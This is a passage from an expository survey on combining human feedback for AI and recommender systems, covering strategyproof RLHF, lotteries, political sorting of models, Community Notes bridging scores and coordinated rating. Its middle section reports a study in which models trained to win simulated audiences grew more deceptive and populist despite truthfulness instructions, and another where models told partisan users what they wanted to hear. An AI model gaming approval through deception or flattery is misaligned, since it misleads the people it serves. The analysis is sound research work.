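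Ordinary chatbot feedback doesn't meet these conditions. Clicking a thumbs-up button involves no payment, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts and performance tests are infeasible with anonymous users. It instead proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and treating a preference for the better model's answer as a sign of careful judgment. This may identify careless raters, but it would miss a careful rater who lies only about the local policy.

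Raters can also collude. Suppose each group has ten members who report separately, so the honest totals are 14 for A and 13 for B. One member of R who reports 0 for A and 1 for B cannot change the result. If three members of R do this, B wins, and none of them pays anything, because B would still win if any one of their reports were removed. One person with three accounts could do the same.

Another problem is that the money collected has to leave the group. In the two-party example, if L's payment of 0.15 went to R as compensation, R could gain by reporting 0.70 for B, which would leave A the winner but raise L's payment to 0.20. *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2008) studies a variant that returns some of the money without encouraging lies, but in many settings none can be returned safely. Even in auctions, where people expect to pay, *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel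 and Milgrom, 2004) describes the multi-item version as popular among academics but little used in practice.

### Combining feedback without payments

Without payments, a developer has to combine feedback in a way that leaves raters nothing to gain by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a rater can manipulate a simple sum of scores. Suppose one rater cares only about feature 1 of an answer and another cares only about feature 2. Answer a has 0.5 of each feature, while answer b has 0.75 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both raters are honest, a wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as the second likes it, their scores for that feature cancel, and b wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Judged by their true preferences, the first rater gains 0.25, but the second loses 0.5.

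With more raters, one liar can do almost unlimited damage by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. But a fully strategyproof method can also perform badly. According to a classic theorem about voting, any rule that nobody can ever manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two candidates. Everyone else may hate what that voter wants, and both candidates may be nearly worthless. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that with k raters, any fully strategyproof form of RLHF may achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case.

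As a compromise, the method lets raters gain only slightly by lying about their preferences. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, with a margin of error. For every feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights instead of the average. It then chooses the model that performs best under the least favorable medians within the margins of error.

Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration because moving an extreme rating farther out doesn't change the middle one. Suppose the policy example had 10 members of L and 11 of R, and the developer chose the answer with the highest median rating. The medians would be 0.50 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.60 for C, so B would win, and L couldn't change that by exaggerating. But A has a higher average than B, 0.69 compared with 0.65. R's majority of one determines the medians, so how strongly L prefers A has no effect on the result.

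Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a rater's gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. The loss of welfare is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term reflects the gap between median and average, which narrows as the number of raters grows. The second reflects errors in the estimates. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. A few dozen contractors might manage this, but millions of users who each rate a handful of answers could not. The guarantee also assumes that the model can change each feature independently, which is doubtful for features such as length and detail.

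Standard RLHF already has some protection against a lone liar. Its pairwise training ranks answers by Borda count, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) identifies as a reason for annotators to misreport. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures the power of a lie by how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would serve that voter at least as well as lying. Under Borda count with m candidates, m − 2 copies are always enough. Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, it can take about half as many copies as there are voters. Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that treats all voters equally and allows any candidate to win can guarantee a number below m − 2 for electorates of every size.

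With three possible answers, one lie is therefore worth at most one extra vote. The limit is much weaker for a prompt with thousands of possible answers, and it doesn't apply to groups that lie together. Suppose L has 11 members and R has 10, and each ballot gives two points to the first choice and one to the second. Honest ballots give B 31 points, A 22 and C 10. If everyone in L falsely ranks B last, A wins with 22 points to C's 21 and B's 20. L gets its favorite, but its lie nearly elects C, the answer with the lowest average approval.

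A lottery removes the incentive to lie. For each question, the system picks a person at random and gives the answer that person prefers. In the original example with equal groups, half the answers would be A and half B, and average approval would be 0.675, compared with 0.70 if everyone received A. The lottery also preserves variety, so with the earlier diversity value of 0.25 per answer, it scores 0.675 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82.

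Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if people's preferences are weighted sums of an answer's features, a single model can match the lottery's average effect on everyone's welfare, or come as close as desired. The developer therefore doesn't need a separate model for each person. However, the lottery ignores how strongly people feel. If nine people slightly prefer an answer that seriously harms a tenth person, the lottery gives that answer nine times out of ten. In the worst case, it loses almost all the achievable welfare. On data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the lottery lost only part of that welfare. Some of the 2,387 chatbot raters still did worse than they would have with random choices, but so did some under ordinary RLHF.

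Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof. This seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, but the two results apply to different models. Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof covers a model that gives answers in the same proportions as consistent raters chose them, on the same questions. Each rater then has a fixed influence on every choice and gains nothing by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues study models that always give the answer with the highest estimated score, so a rater who lies can change which answer the model gives. The more a developer optimizes a model toward the top-scoring answer, the more strategic raters matter. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't think misreporting is a major problem for chatbots yet, but they expect it to matter more as AI systems make decisions over which people openly compete.

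### Creators who respond to recommendations

Content creators on a recommender platform can act strategically too. Craig Boutilier and colleagues have proposed treating users, creators and advertisers as one ecosystem, because recommendations affect what creators later offer. Their work covers the case where creators need a minimum audience to stay in business.

Suppose a platform has 100 users and two creators. Ninety users value the mainstream creator at 0.8 and the niche creator at 0.7. The other ten value the niche creator at 1 and the mainstream creator at 0.4. If everyone sees their favorite, the total value is 82, but the niche creator has only ten viewers. If that creator needs 15 to continue and quits, the total falls to 76. Sending five mainstream users to the niche creator would lower the total by 0.5, to 81.5, and keep it there because the niche creator would stay. A system that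 rates each recommendation separately would not choose this, since each of the five users would have preferred the mainstream creator's video.

The platform needs to know how many viewers the niche creator requires, and the creator has a reason to overstate the number. If the platform believed a claim of 40, it would divert 30 users instead of five. A bonus for rare content has a similar weakness, because creators can change whatever makes a video count as rare without offering anything new. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* compares strategic feedback to content moderation, where users learn to adapt their posts to pass a filter. In both cases, the system's rules change the data it later receives, so a designer has to test a rule against people's responses to it as well as against past data.

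### What models learn when they compete for an audience

Companies that compete for approval may also lower their standards. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 audience members simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the message most of the audience preferred. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

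GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation, such as naming a material that the product description didn't mention or giving a wrong death toll. The win rate is the share of contests the trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
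| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts increased by 188.6%, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in their campaign statements and encouraged harmful behavior more often in their social media posts. But deception was not always what won over the audience. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more often, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales.

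These gains depend on what competitors do. A seller wins about 56% of customers if it trains its Llama model and its rival does not. If both train, each wins 50%, and both mislead customers slightly more often than before. Neither can then return to the old model alone without losing customers, although each would still win 50% if both returned together.

The result depends partly on how El and Zou simulated the audience. They repeated the experiment with people described by age, education and income instead of by short biographies. Again, the models won more often, and misrepresentation and populism rose, by an average of 18% and 19% of their starting levels. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

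One test with real people supports the simulated gains. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated rate. The test covered only sales and asked which description would make people more likely to buy. Real customers can also look up a product, return it and avoid the seller next time. El and Zou acknowledge that people with outside knowledge may penalize fabrication, which would weaken the incentive to deceive. This deterrent is probably weaker for claims that people can't easily check.

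### How political groups can pull models apart

Competition can also divide an audience along political lines. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which people choose a model that suits their politics, the model learns from their feedback, and it then attracts more people like them.

An earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans provides evidence for the first step. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when correct answers earned them money. Seventy-one percent returned to a model they had previously preferred.

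To test the second step, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback based on opinion surveys. One model's feedback came from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's from the reverse. The researchers then asked both models 160 survey questions that were not in the training data and on which the parties differed most. The table shows how often the two models in a pair chose different answers, averaged over five runs.

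| Model | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1% |

In all 15 runs, the average difference was in the expected political direction. Some of the differences may still be random, because the study did not compare models trained separately on the same mix of feedback. The effect was smaller with gentler training, where Qwen and Mistral pairs disagreed on only 3% to 4% of questions. The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test and is probably more extreme than the split in today's chatbot audiences.

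The models did more than memorize opinions on particular subjects. When the researchers removed a whole policy area from the training data, Qwen pairs still disagreed on 39.8% of questions in that area, again mostly along party lines. The other two models showed less consistent effects.

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated the whole cycle with 5,000 users and four models, each with a political position between −1 and 1. After each round, a model's position z changes to

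z + η(f − z) − λz

where f is the average position in its users' feedback, η is how strongly the model responds to it, and λ is how strongly training pulls the model back toward neutral.

A simplified version with two models shows how the cycle can sustain itself. Half the users are at −0.4 and half at 0.4, and the models start at −0.05 and 0.05. If users care a good deal about political fit, about 60% choose the model closer to them. The average user of the right-leaning model is then at 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.08, farther right than the model. Feedback from its users moves the model to the right, which attracts more right-leaning users. With η at 0.05 and λ at 0.01, the models settle near −0.26 and 0.26. If users care half as much about political fit, or λ is five times as large, the models return to the center. The choice experiment is consistent with either level of concern about political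 fit, so it can't show whether real models would drift apart.

Suppose that in the policy example, 90% of L and 10% of R use one company's model, and everyone else uses another company's. Each model gives the answer with the highest average approval among its own users. The first gives A, which its users rate 0.86, and the second gives B, which its users rate 0.65. Average approval across the population rises to 0.755, from 0.70 when everyone received A. But a random member of L and a random member of R now receive the same answer only 18% of the time, instead of always. The change doesn't show up in either company's ratings, and users have no reason to complain about it.

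Pooling the feedback breaks the cycle. Törnberg and colleagues replaced increasing shares of each model's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. Disagreement fell from 31.9% with no pooling to 16.9% with half the feedback pooled and 3.8% with all of it pooled. They tested only one very small model, with a single run at each level of pooling, so the exact figures may not hold for larger systems. In their simulation of the whole market, randomly reassigning feedback among the models also removed most of the divergence.

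A model trained on pooled feedback can still tell each group what it wants to hear. In another exploratory test, the researchers trained models on feedback from Democrats and Republicans, with each user's party identified. Mistral then gave the two groups different answers to 19% to 24% of questions, while Qwen did so for only 3% to 4%. A developer that pools feedback therefore also has to check whether its model changes its answers according to the user's politics.

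### What one developer can do alone

A developer can use medians or lotteries to combine feedback without anyone's permission. It can also pull its model more strongly toward a neutral starting point and test how the model would change with a different mix of users. Some companies already restrict certain uses. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on election content, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they found no comparable limits on training for sales or social media engagement.

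A developer can imitate pooling without its competitors' data. If 90% of its users belong to L, it can give each rating from R nine times as much weight, so that the two groups count equally. This works only if its few R users are typical of R, which is doubtful because they chose a model that most of their group avoids.

The company with mostly R users would lose by doing this. Equal weights would lead it to give A, which its users rate 0.54 on average, instead of B, which they rate 0.65. Some of them would probably leave for a competitor that kept giving B. The company with mostly L users would give A either way, so it could support pooling without losing anything. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets, common evaluation standards and independent audits. They think governments may need to create them because companies have reasons to protect their data and please their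 existing users. These measures wouldn't require companies to exchange raw user data.

Deceptive sales messages also call for rules that apply to every seller. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act already prohibits deceptive commercial practices. If regulators enforce it against AI-written pitches, a seller that keeps its model truthful is less likely to lose sales to rivals that don't. For harms without a known price, Ng and colleagues describe cap and trade as an alternative to a corrective charge. An authority limits the total harm and issues permits that companies can trade, so the market sets the price. This works for pollution because inspectors can measure each factory's emissions, but regulators have no comparable way to measure how much one company's model contributes to homogenization or political division.

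Companies that agreed to pool feedback would still have to decide how much weight to give each group. In the policy example, those weights determine whether every model gives A or B.

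## Scoring answers by approval from opposed groups

Bridging-based ranking avoids setting those weights by hand. It favors items that win approval from people who usually disagree with one another. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines the goal more broadly as an increase in mutual understanding and trust across divides, which makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. A system is bridging to the extent that its choices about what people see cause such an increase, so the same recommender system can bridge or polarize depending on its settings. The goal is not to make everyone believe the same things, since people can come to understand their opponents without changing their own views.

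### Agreement instead of a price

To penalize answers for increasing polarization, a developer would have to estimate how much each answer adds to it. Bridging-based ranking avoids this estimate by using agreement between opposed groups as a proxy for the social good. Ovadya and Thorburn describe this kind of ranking, in economic terms, as a subsidy that counters the existing rewards for divisive behavior.

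The simplest bridging signal is what Ovadya and Thorburn call diverse approval. An item scores well if people who would normally disagree with its creator approve of it. Such approval may indicate accuracy and good faith, and an endorsement from an unexpected ally may lead others to reconsider. Ovadya and Thorburn regard the evidence for this signal as limited. They expect most bridging signals to remain rules of thumb, since nobody can measure how every post affects relations between groups.

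A platform could get closer to the goal by asking users in surveys how warmly they feel toward each party, from 0 to 100. The gap between their warmth toward their own side and toward the other is called affective polarization. Frequent surveys would burden users, so the platform would have to predict most of the answers. Approval data is plentiful, but scoring by it may reward the wrong things. Cat memes appeal to both sides, and creators might learn to produce "bridging-bait" that pleases both without helping them understand each other.

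A developer who wants to combine bridging with ordinary approval also has to choose how much weight to give each. In the contested local policy example, suppose each answer's score is a mixture of its average rating and the lower of its two group ratings, with weight w on the lower one. Answer A then scores 0.70 − 0.20w and answer B scores 0.65 whatever the weight, so B wins only if w exceeds 0.25.

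### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-studied bridging system is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. X infers contributors' viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, rather than asking about their politics.

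Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the original method, which takes its name from the pilot program. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The global term μ is how favorable ratings are in general, and the rater term i_u is how lenient this user is. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a single line. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note term i_n is the approval left after the model accounts for the other terms, and X uses only this term to decide whether to publish the note.

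Training chooses all these numbers together to minimize

Σ(r − r̂)² + λ_i(Σi_u² + Σi_n² + μ²) + λ_f(Σf_u² + Σf_n²)

The first sum runs over all observed ratings r and penalizes wrong predictions. The remaining terms penalize large values, a technique called regularization that prevents a few ratings from moving the estimates too far. These terms count each rater and each note only once, so the penalty on a note matters less as it receives more ratings. The weight λ_i is 0.15 and λ_f is 0.03, so the penalty for explaining approval by the note's general helpfulness has five times the weight of the penalty for explaining it by shared viewpoint.

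This difference produces most of the bridging. Suppose everyone who has rated a note has a viewpoint factor of +1 and rated it 1, and the global and rater terms are zero. The model can attribute this support to the note term, the note's viewpoint factor or both. The fit with the lowest penalty makes the note's viewpoint factor five times as large as the note term. Because the two together can't exceed 1, the note term stays below 1/6, or about 0.17, no matter how many people on that side approve. If equally many people at −1 also rate the note 1, the note's viewpoint factor can't account for the support, and the note term approaches 1 as ratings accumulate.

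The 2022 procedure has four steps:

1. Remove notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.
2. Fit the model and label each note provisionally. A note term of at least 0.40 means "helpful", one of −0.08 or less means "not helpful", and anything in between means "needs more ratings".
3. Remove raters whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of these labels, along with authors whose own notes did badly.
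4. Fit the model again to the remaining ratings and apply the same thresholds.

The third step removed about half of the raters and ratings in the pilot. It counted only ratings from a note's first 48 hours, before X released the data, so that nobody could earn a good record by copying the result.

X has since added conditions. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes a system that recalculates scores for about three million notes and 1.5 million raters every hour. A note still needs a note term of at least 0.40, but its viewpoint factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and its helpful ratings must outnumber its unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. X briefly holds back a note that qualifies, and the note's status can change for two weeks after it is created.

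Additional models cover particular topics and groups of users. Since November 2025, another model, the Gaussian scorer, has allowed some notes to be published with fewer ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that all of these models still represent each viewpoint as a position on a single line.

Facebook, Instagram and Threads now have a similar feature, which Meta's *Community Notes* presents as a replacement for outside fact-checkers. The feature's algorithm combines separate measures of helpfulness and consensus into one score, according to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

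### Two bridging scores for the policy answers

The simplest way to apply bridging to the policy example is to score each answer by the lower of its two group ratings. The Community Notes model gives a different result. Suppose members of L have a viewpoint factor of +1 and members of R have −1, the global and rater terms are zero, and there is no regularization. Answer A's note term plus its viewpoint factor must then equal 0.90, and its note term minus its viewpoint factor must equal 0.50, which gives a note term of 0.70 and a viewpoint factor of 0.20.

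| Answer | Rating by L | Rating by R | Lower rating | Note term | Viewpoint factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

B ranks higher by the lower rating, while A ranks higher by the note term. Regularization wouldn't reverse this result if both groups rated equally often, because it would shrink every note term by the same proportion.

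Both scores are versions of economists' social welfare functions. Taking the lower rating applies the worst-off-first rule to groups instead of individuals. The note term is a sum that weights both groups equally, however many raters each has. Bridging therefore still requires choosing how to combine people's interests, even though it avoids having to decide how much weight to give polarization.

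The note term has an advantage over the raw average when most raters come from one group. If 80% of raters come from L, A's raw average rises to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, but its note term stays at 0.70. The note term makes the same correction as giving R's ratings extra weight, but the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to R.

Correcting for a lopsided audience can also favor the more divisive answer. If 80% of raters come from R, A's raw average is 0.58, so a system that maximized average approval would give B. A's note term is still 0.70, so the bridging model would give A. B would have the higher note term only if R's rating of A fell below 0.40.

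X's newer limit on viewpoint factors excludes only extreme cases. An answer that L rated 1 and R rated 0 would have a note term of 0.50, above the publication threshold, and a viewpoint factor of 0.50, just outside the permitted range. Answer A's viewpoint factor of 0.20 would be well within that range.

### Whether the selected notes appeal to both parties

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method on Twitter users who weren't contributors. They randomly assigned people to see a potentially misleading post either alone or with a note, then asked whether they agreed with the post's main claim. A separate group rated how helpful the notes were. They surveyed 7,387 people in December 2021 to compare several ways of selecting notes, and 15,935 people in April 2022 to evaluate the chosen algorithm.

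In December, people who saw notes selected by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw no note. For notes selected by the earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", the reduction was 22%. Democrats rated the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans, whom the earlier selection had served less well, rated them about 10 points more helpful.

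The April survey found a smaller reduction in agreement, 26%. This is probably the safer estimate, because Twitter had used the December results to choose the algorithm, and results used to choose an algorithm tend to overstate how well it works. The April survey also included notes with scores too low for publication, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

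Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans, though at least 70% of each party found them helpful or were neutral. The study is good evidence that bridging selects notes with more support across party lines than a simple supermajority does, although the researchers worked for the company developing the system.

### A second line of disagreement

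Wojcik and colleagues used one viewpoint factor because a second improved predictions only slightly in their small pilot. Andreou and Sirivianos repeated the test with far more data. They fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes and compared versions with different numbers of factors on a smaller, later set of ratings. The typical error in predicting ratings the model had not used was 0.377 with no viewpoint factor, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. A third factor reduced it only to 0.289.

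The first factor seems to separate left from right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine are farthest from its center. To check that the second factor didn't just reflect those topics, they estimated raters' positions on both factors from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of COVID-19 and Ukraine notes. The second position improved the predictions more than the first. This shows that a second viewpoint carries over between topics, but not that the viewpoint is trust in institutions.

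The second division also coincides with large differences in publication rates. Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that least divided raters politically and kept those with at least 100 ratings. X had published 71.5% of the notes closest to the center of the second line but only 11.7% of those farthest from it. A model with two factors also gives the farthest notes low note terms, so adding a factor would not get them published under the present rule. Some of these notes may be less helpful, but the current model records them as having low general appeal even though people at one end of the second line rate them helpful.

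How the developer divides residents into groups matters, as a variant of the policy example shows. Suppose half of each group trusts the town council. Residents who trust the council rate answer B 0.95 and the others rate B 0.35, so L and R each still rate B 0.65 on average. Ratings of A and C don't depend on trust. The table shows each answer's lowest group rating when the developer divides residents in different ways.

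| Division | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and R | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | B |
| Trust and distrust | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.60 | A |
| All four combinations | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.60 | C |

Each answer wins under one way of dividing the raters. Requiring agreement across more divisions would leave even fewer notes eligible, while accepting agreement across any one division would mean publishing notes that badly divide people in another way. Ovadya and Thorburn had already asked how to tell deep political divides from harmless differences, such as those between librarians and people who like fishing. Ratings alone can show that a division exists, but not whether a society needs to bridge it.

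### Raters before and after bridging began

A new scoring rule can also change how people rate. Community Notes switched from a supermajority rule to bridging on February 28, 2022, and announced the change to contributors in a banner. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors.

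Raters' estimated viewpoints became less concentrated in two opposing camps. A measure of how neatly contributors divided into such camps, based on how they rated one another's notes, fell from 0.740 to 0.649. At the same time, the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, though this negativity followed party lines less closely.

One possible reason is that new contributors had to earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the eventual consensus. Spotting an obvious flaw and choosing "not helpful" is easier than checking every source before choosing "helpful". If this explanation is right, the rise in criticism comes from how X rewards raters rather than from bridging itself.

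The study can't show that bridging caused either change, because the platform and its contributors were also changing in other ways. Bertani and colleagues still found the shift away from two camps when they looked only at people who contributed in both periods, so new members can't be the whole explanation. But the shift was in how people rated notes, and they may not have felt any warmer toward their opponents.

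There is also no clear evidence that the notes got better. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wojcik and colleagues' survey is stronger evidence on quality because it compared selection rules over the same period and used random assignment.

### Good notes that never get enough ratings

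X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, and they appear an average of 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte traces part of the problem to regularization. Let q be the average rating that a note receives after subtracting the global, rater and viewpoint terms. With k ratings, the note term is approximately

i_n = q · k / (k + 8.97)

The penalty has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings that show no sign of helpfulness. A note with q = 0.60 needs 18 real ratings to reach the threshold of 0.40. At q = 0.50 it needs 36, and at q = 0.45 it needs 72. The penalty protects against publishing a bad note because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also makes publication depend on how much attention a note gets.

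In a reconstruction of X's system, Laprevotte found 529,847 unpublished notes that met the main model's other conditions. About a third of them, 178,783, would pass if they received more ratings of the same quality, but many will not. Among the older notes in this group, 44.3% received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third.

Under this formula, a favorable rating can also remove a note from view. A note with 36 ratings and q = 0.50 has a note term just above 0.400. If one more person gives it a rating 0.30 above what the other terms predict, the note term falls to about 0.398 and the note no longer qualifies, because the new rating is below the average that the note needs to maintain.

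As a remedy, Laprevotte proposes that X publish a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five earlier notes that X published. The measures include support, opposition and the number of raters on each side, and further checks guard against weak evidence. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 to the ones that X published. Among randomly selected raters, 85.8% of ratings of the added notes were favorable, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X's own system published, a difference within the margin of error. A replay can't show how earlier publication would have changed later ratings.

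The shortage of raters is worst in small languages. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek script received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X published 7.8% of the Greek notes and 10.9% of all notes. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate was 11.7%, which suggests that the rule itself wasn't biased against Greek. An AI assistant that used this method would face a similar problem on local questions, since few people on either side may rate the answers.

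### Coordinated rating

Bridging makes it harder for one group to promote its own content, because more approval from the same group adds little to the note term. Blocking content is easier, because under the lower-rating rule a low rating from either group is enough. If L rates answers B and C at 0.40, their scores fall below A's score of 0.50, and A, L's favorite, wins.

People already organize ratings in this way. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its owner's posts as unhelpful. The note lost its "helpful" status about a day later. This doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, since ordinary ratings can also change a note's status. The investigation found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another one.

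X's filters remove raters with poor records, which makes attacks with new accounts harder. Established accounts are a greater risk. In Laprevotte's tests of X's system, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, whereas even five could get only 4.0% of targeted notes published. Adding the rule based on earlier notes reduced the share suppressed to 5.6% but increased the share published to 17.7%. A designer can shift the system's weakness from blocking good notes to publishing bad ones, but stronger protection against both would probably mean waiting for more ratings, which already delays publication.

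Laprevotte also cites research showing that accounts can manipulate the algorithm by pretending to agree across party lines. The model infers viewpoints from past ratings, so it can't distinguish a real change of mind from a faked one.

### What bridging does not guarantee

Bridging-based ranking has no theory comparable to that of mechanism design, which has proofs of exactly what its payment rules and lotteries achieve and under which assumptions. Laprevotte points out that this lack of theory makes strategic behavior hard to predict, so researchers have to test the system to discover its properties. The rule based on earlier notes has some proven properties, for example that a supporting rating can never disqualify a note, but only if the estimates of raters' viewpoints stay fixed.

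Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compare bridging with voting rules that protect minorities. One such protection is justified representation. If a system selects five opinions to represent 100 people, any 20 people who approve of the same opinion are a large enough group to deserve representation. At least one of them must then approve of something on the final list. Scoring each opinion by its lowest group approval doesn't provide even this modest guarantee, because an opinion that matters deeply to 20 people and appeals to nobody else would score close to zero.

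Hafid and colleagues tested several selection rules on statements by Americans about the right to protest, dividing participants into five political groups. On the questions where opinions differed most, more people approved of at least one selected statement under bridging than when the most popular statements were chosen. Rules designed to ensure representation usually did better still when the list was short. Bridging found the statements with the broadest agreement. These results suggest using bridging to find common ground and adding a representation rule wherever a system can show several answers. However, the researchers used existing votes and did not observe how people would react to the lists.

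These scoring methods protect a minority only if the model represents it as a separate group. If R made up 10% of raters, the lower-rating rule would still give it a veto, and the note term would still give it half the weight. A minority spread evenly across L and R would have no such protection. In the town council example, B wins the comparison between L and R even though half of all residents rate it 0.35.

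The filters also reduce the influence of raters who disagree with the provisional result too often, even when those raters are right. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an argument that this pressures minority raters to conform, and a proposal to weight raters by how reliable their ratings are instead of how often they agree with the consensus. That would protect consistent dissenters, but it would require a definition of reliability that doesn't depend on agreement.

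### Agreement and truth

The broadest objection is that two groups can agree on something false or disagree about something true. Wojcik and colleagues recognized that people may approve of misleading notes that fit their existing beliefs. Their survey showed that notes made people less likely to accept a post's claim, but it didn't independently measure whether the notes were correct. Laprevotte cites separate evidence that medical professionals judged 98% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes they examined to be accurate. Notes can cite sources that raters can check, which probably helps. An answer about what a town should do can't be checked in the same way, and if C were the correct answer to a factual part of the question, neither bridging score would show it.

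Requiring agreement can also keep true notes from being published, because one side may never support them enough. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, but 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. ISD, a nonprofit that studies online disinformation, describes a "paradox of consensus" in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025): the program may be trusted because it avoids the most contentious claims, so publishing more notes on them could reduce that trust. ISD also found a median delay of more than 15 hours before a helpful note appeared on a misleading post, by which time most people who would see the post had seen it.

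Ovadya and Thorburn argue that bridging should make conflict more constructive without settling it, and that designers still have to decide where bridging is appropriate and how heavily to weight it. On this view, a low bridging score is no reason to treat a claim as false. Andreou and Sirivianos recommend fact-checking that doesn't depend on bridging where there are too few raters to establish agreement. Separating the two would also suit an assistant, which could check factual claims against evidence and use bridging only to choose among answers that pass. Training a model on the bridging score alone would reward it for leaving out any fact that one side disliked.

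## Training language models on a bridging score

Community Notes can only choose among notes that somebody has already written. A language model could learn to write new notes that earn high bridging scores. Li, De and colleagues named this idea reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025). They proposed that people and AI systems both write notes, but that only people rate them.

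### Predicting how each side would rate a draft

RLCF would learn from the public record of Community Notes ratings in four steps:

1. The language model drafts a note for a post.
2. A reward model predicts how raters of different types would rate the draft.
3. The system combines these predictions into an expected note term, the approval left after the scoring model accounts for viewpoints.
4. Training makes drafts with a high expected note term more likely.

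A simpler reward model would predict the final note term directly. Li and colleagues prefer to predict ratings by type because they want the reward to draw on the range of views in the community. Predicting ratings also separates a note's quality from the number of ratings it gets. Under the Community Notes formula, a note whose adjusted ratings average 0.60 has a note term of 0.41 after 20 ratings and 0.55 after 100, so a model trained on final scores would partly learn which posts attract raters. With predicted ratings, a developer can give every draft a panel of the same size and mix of viewpoints, and can see which side objects to it.

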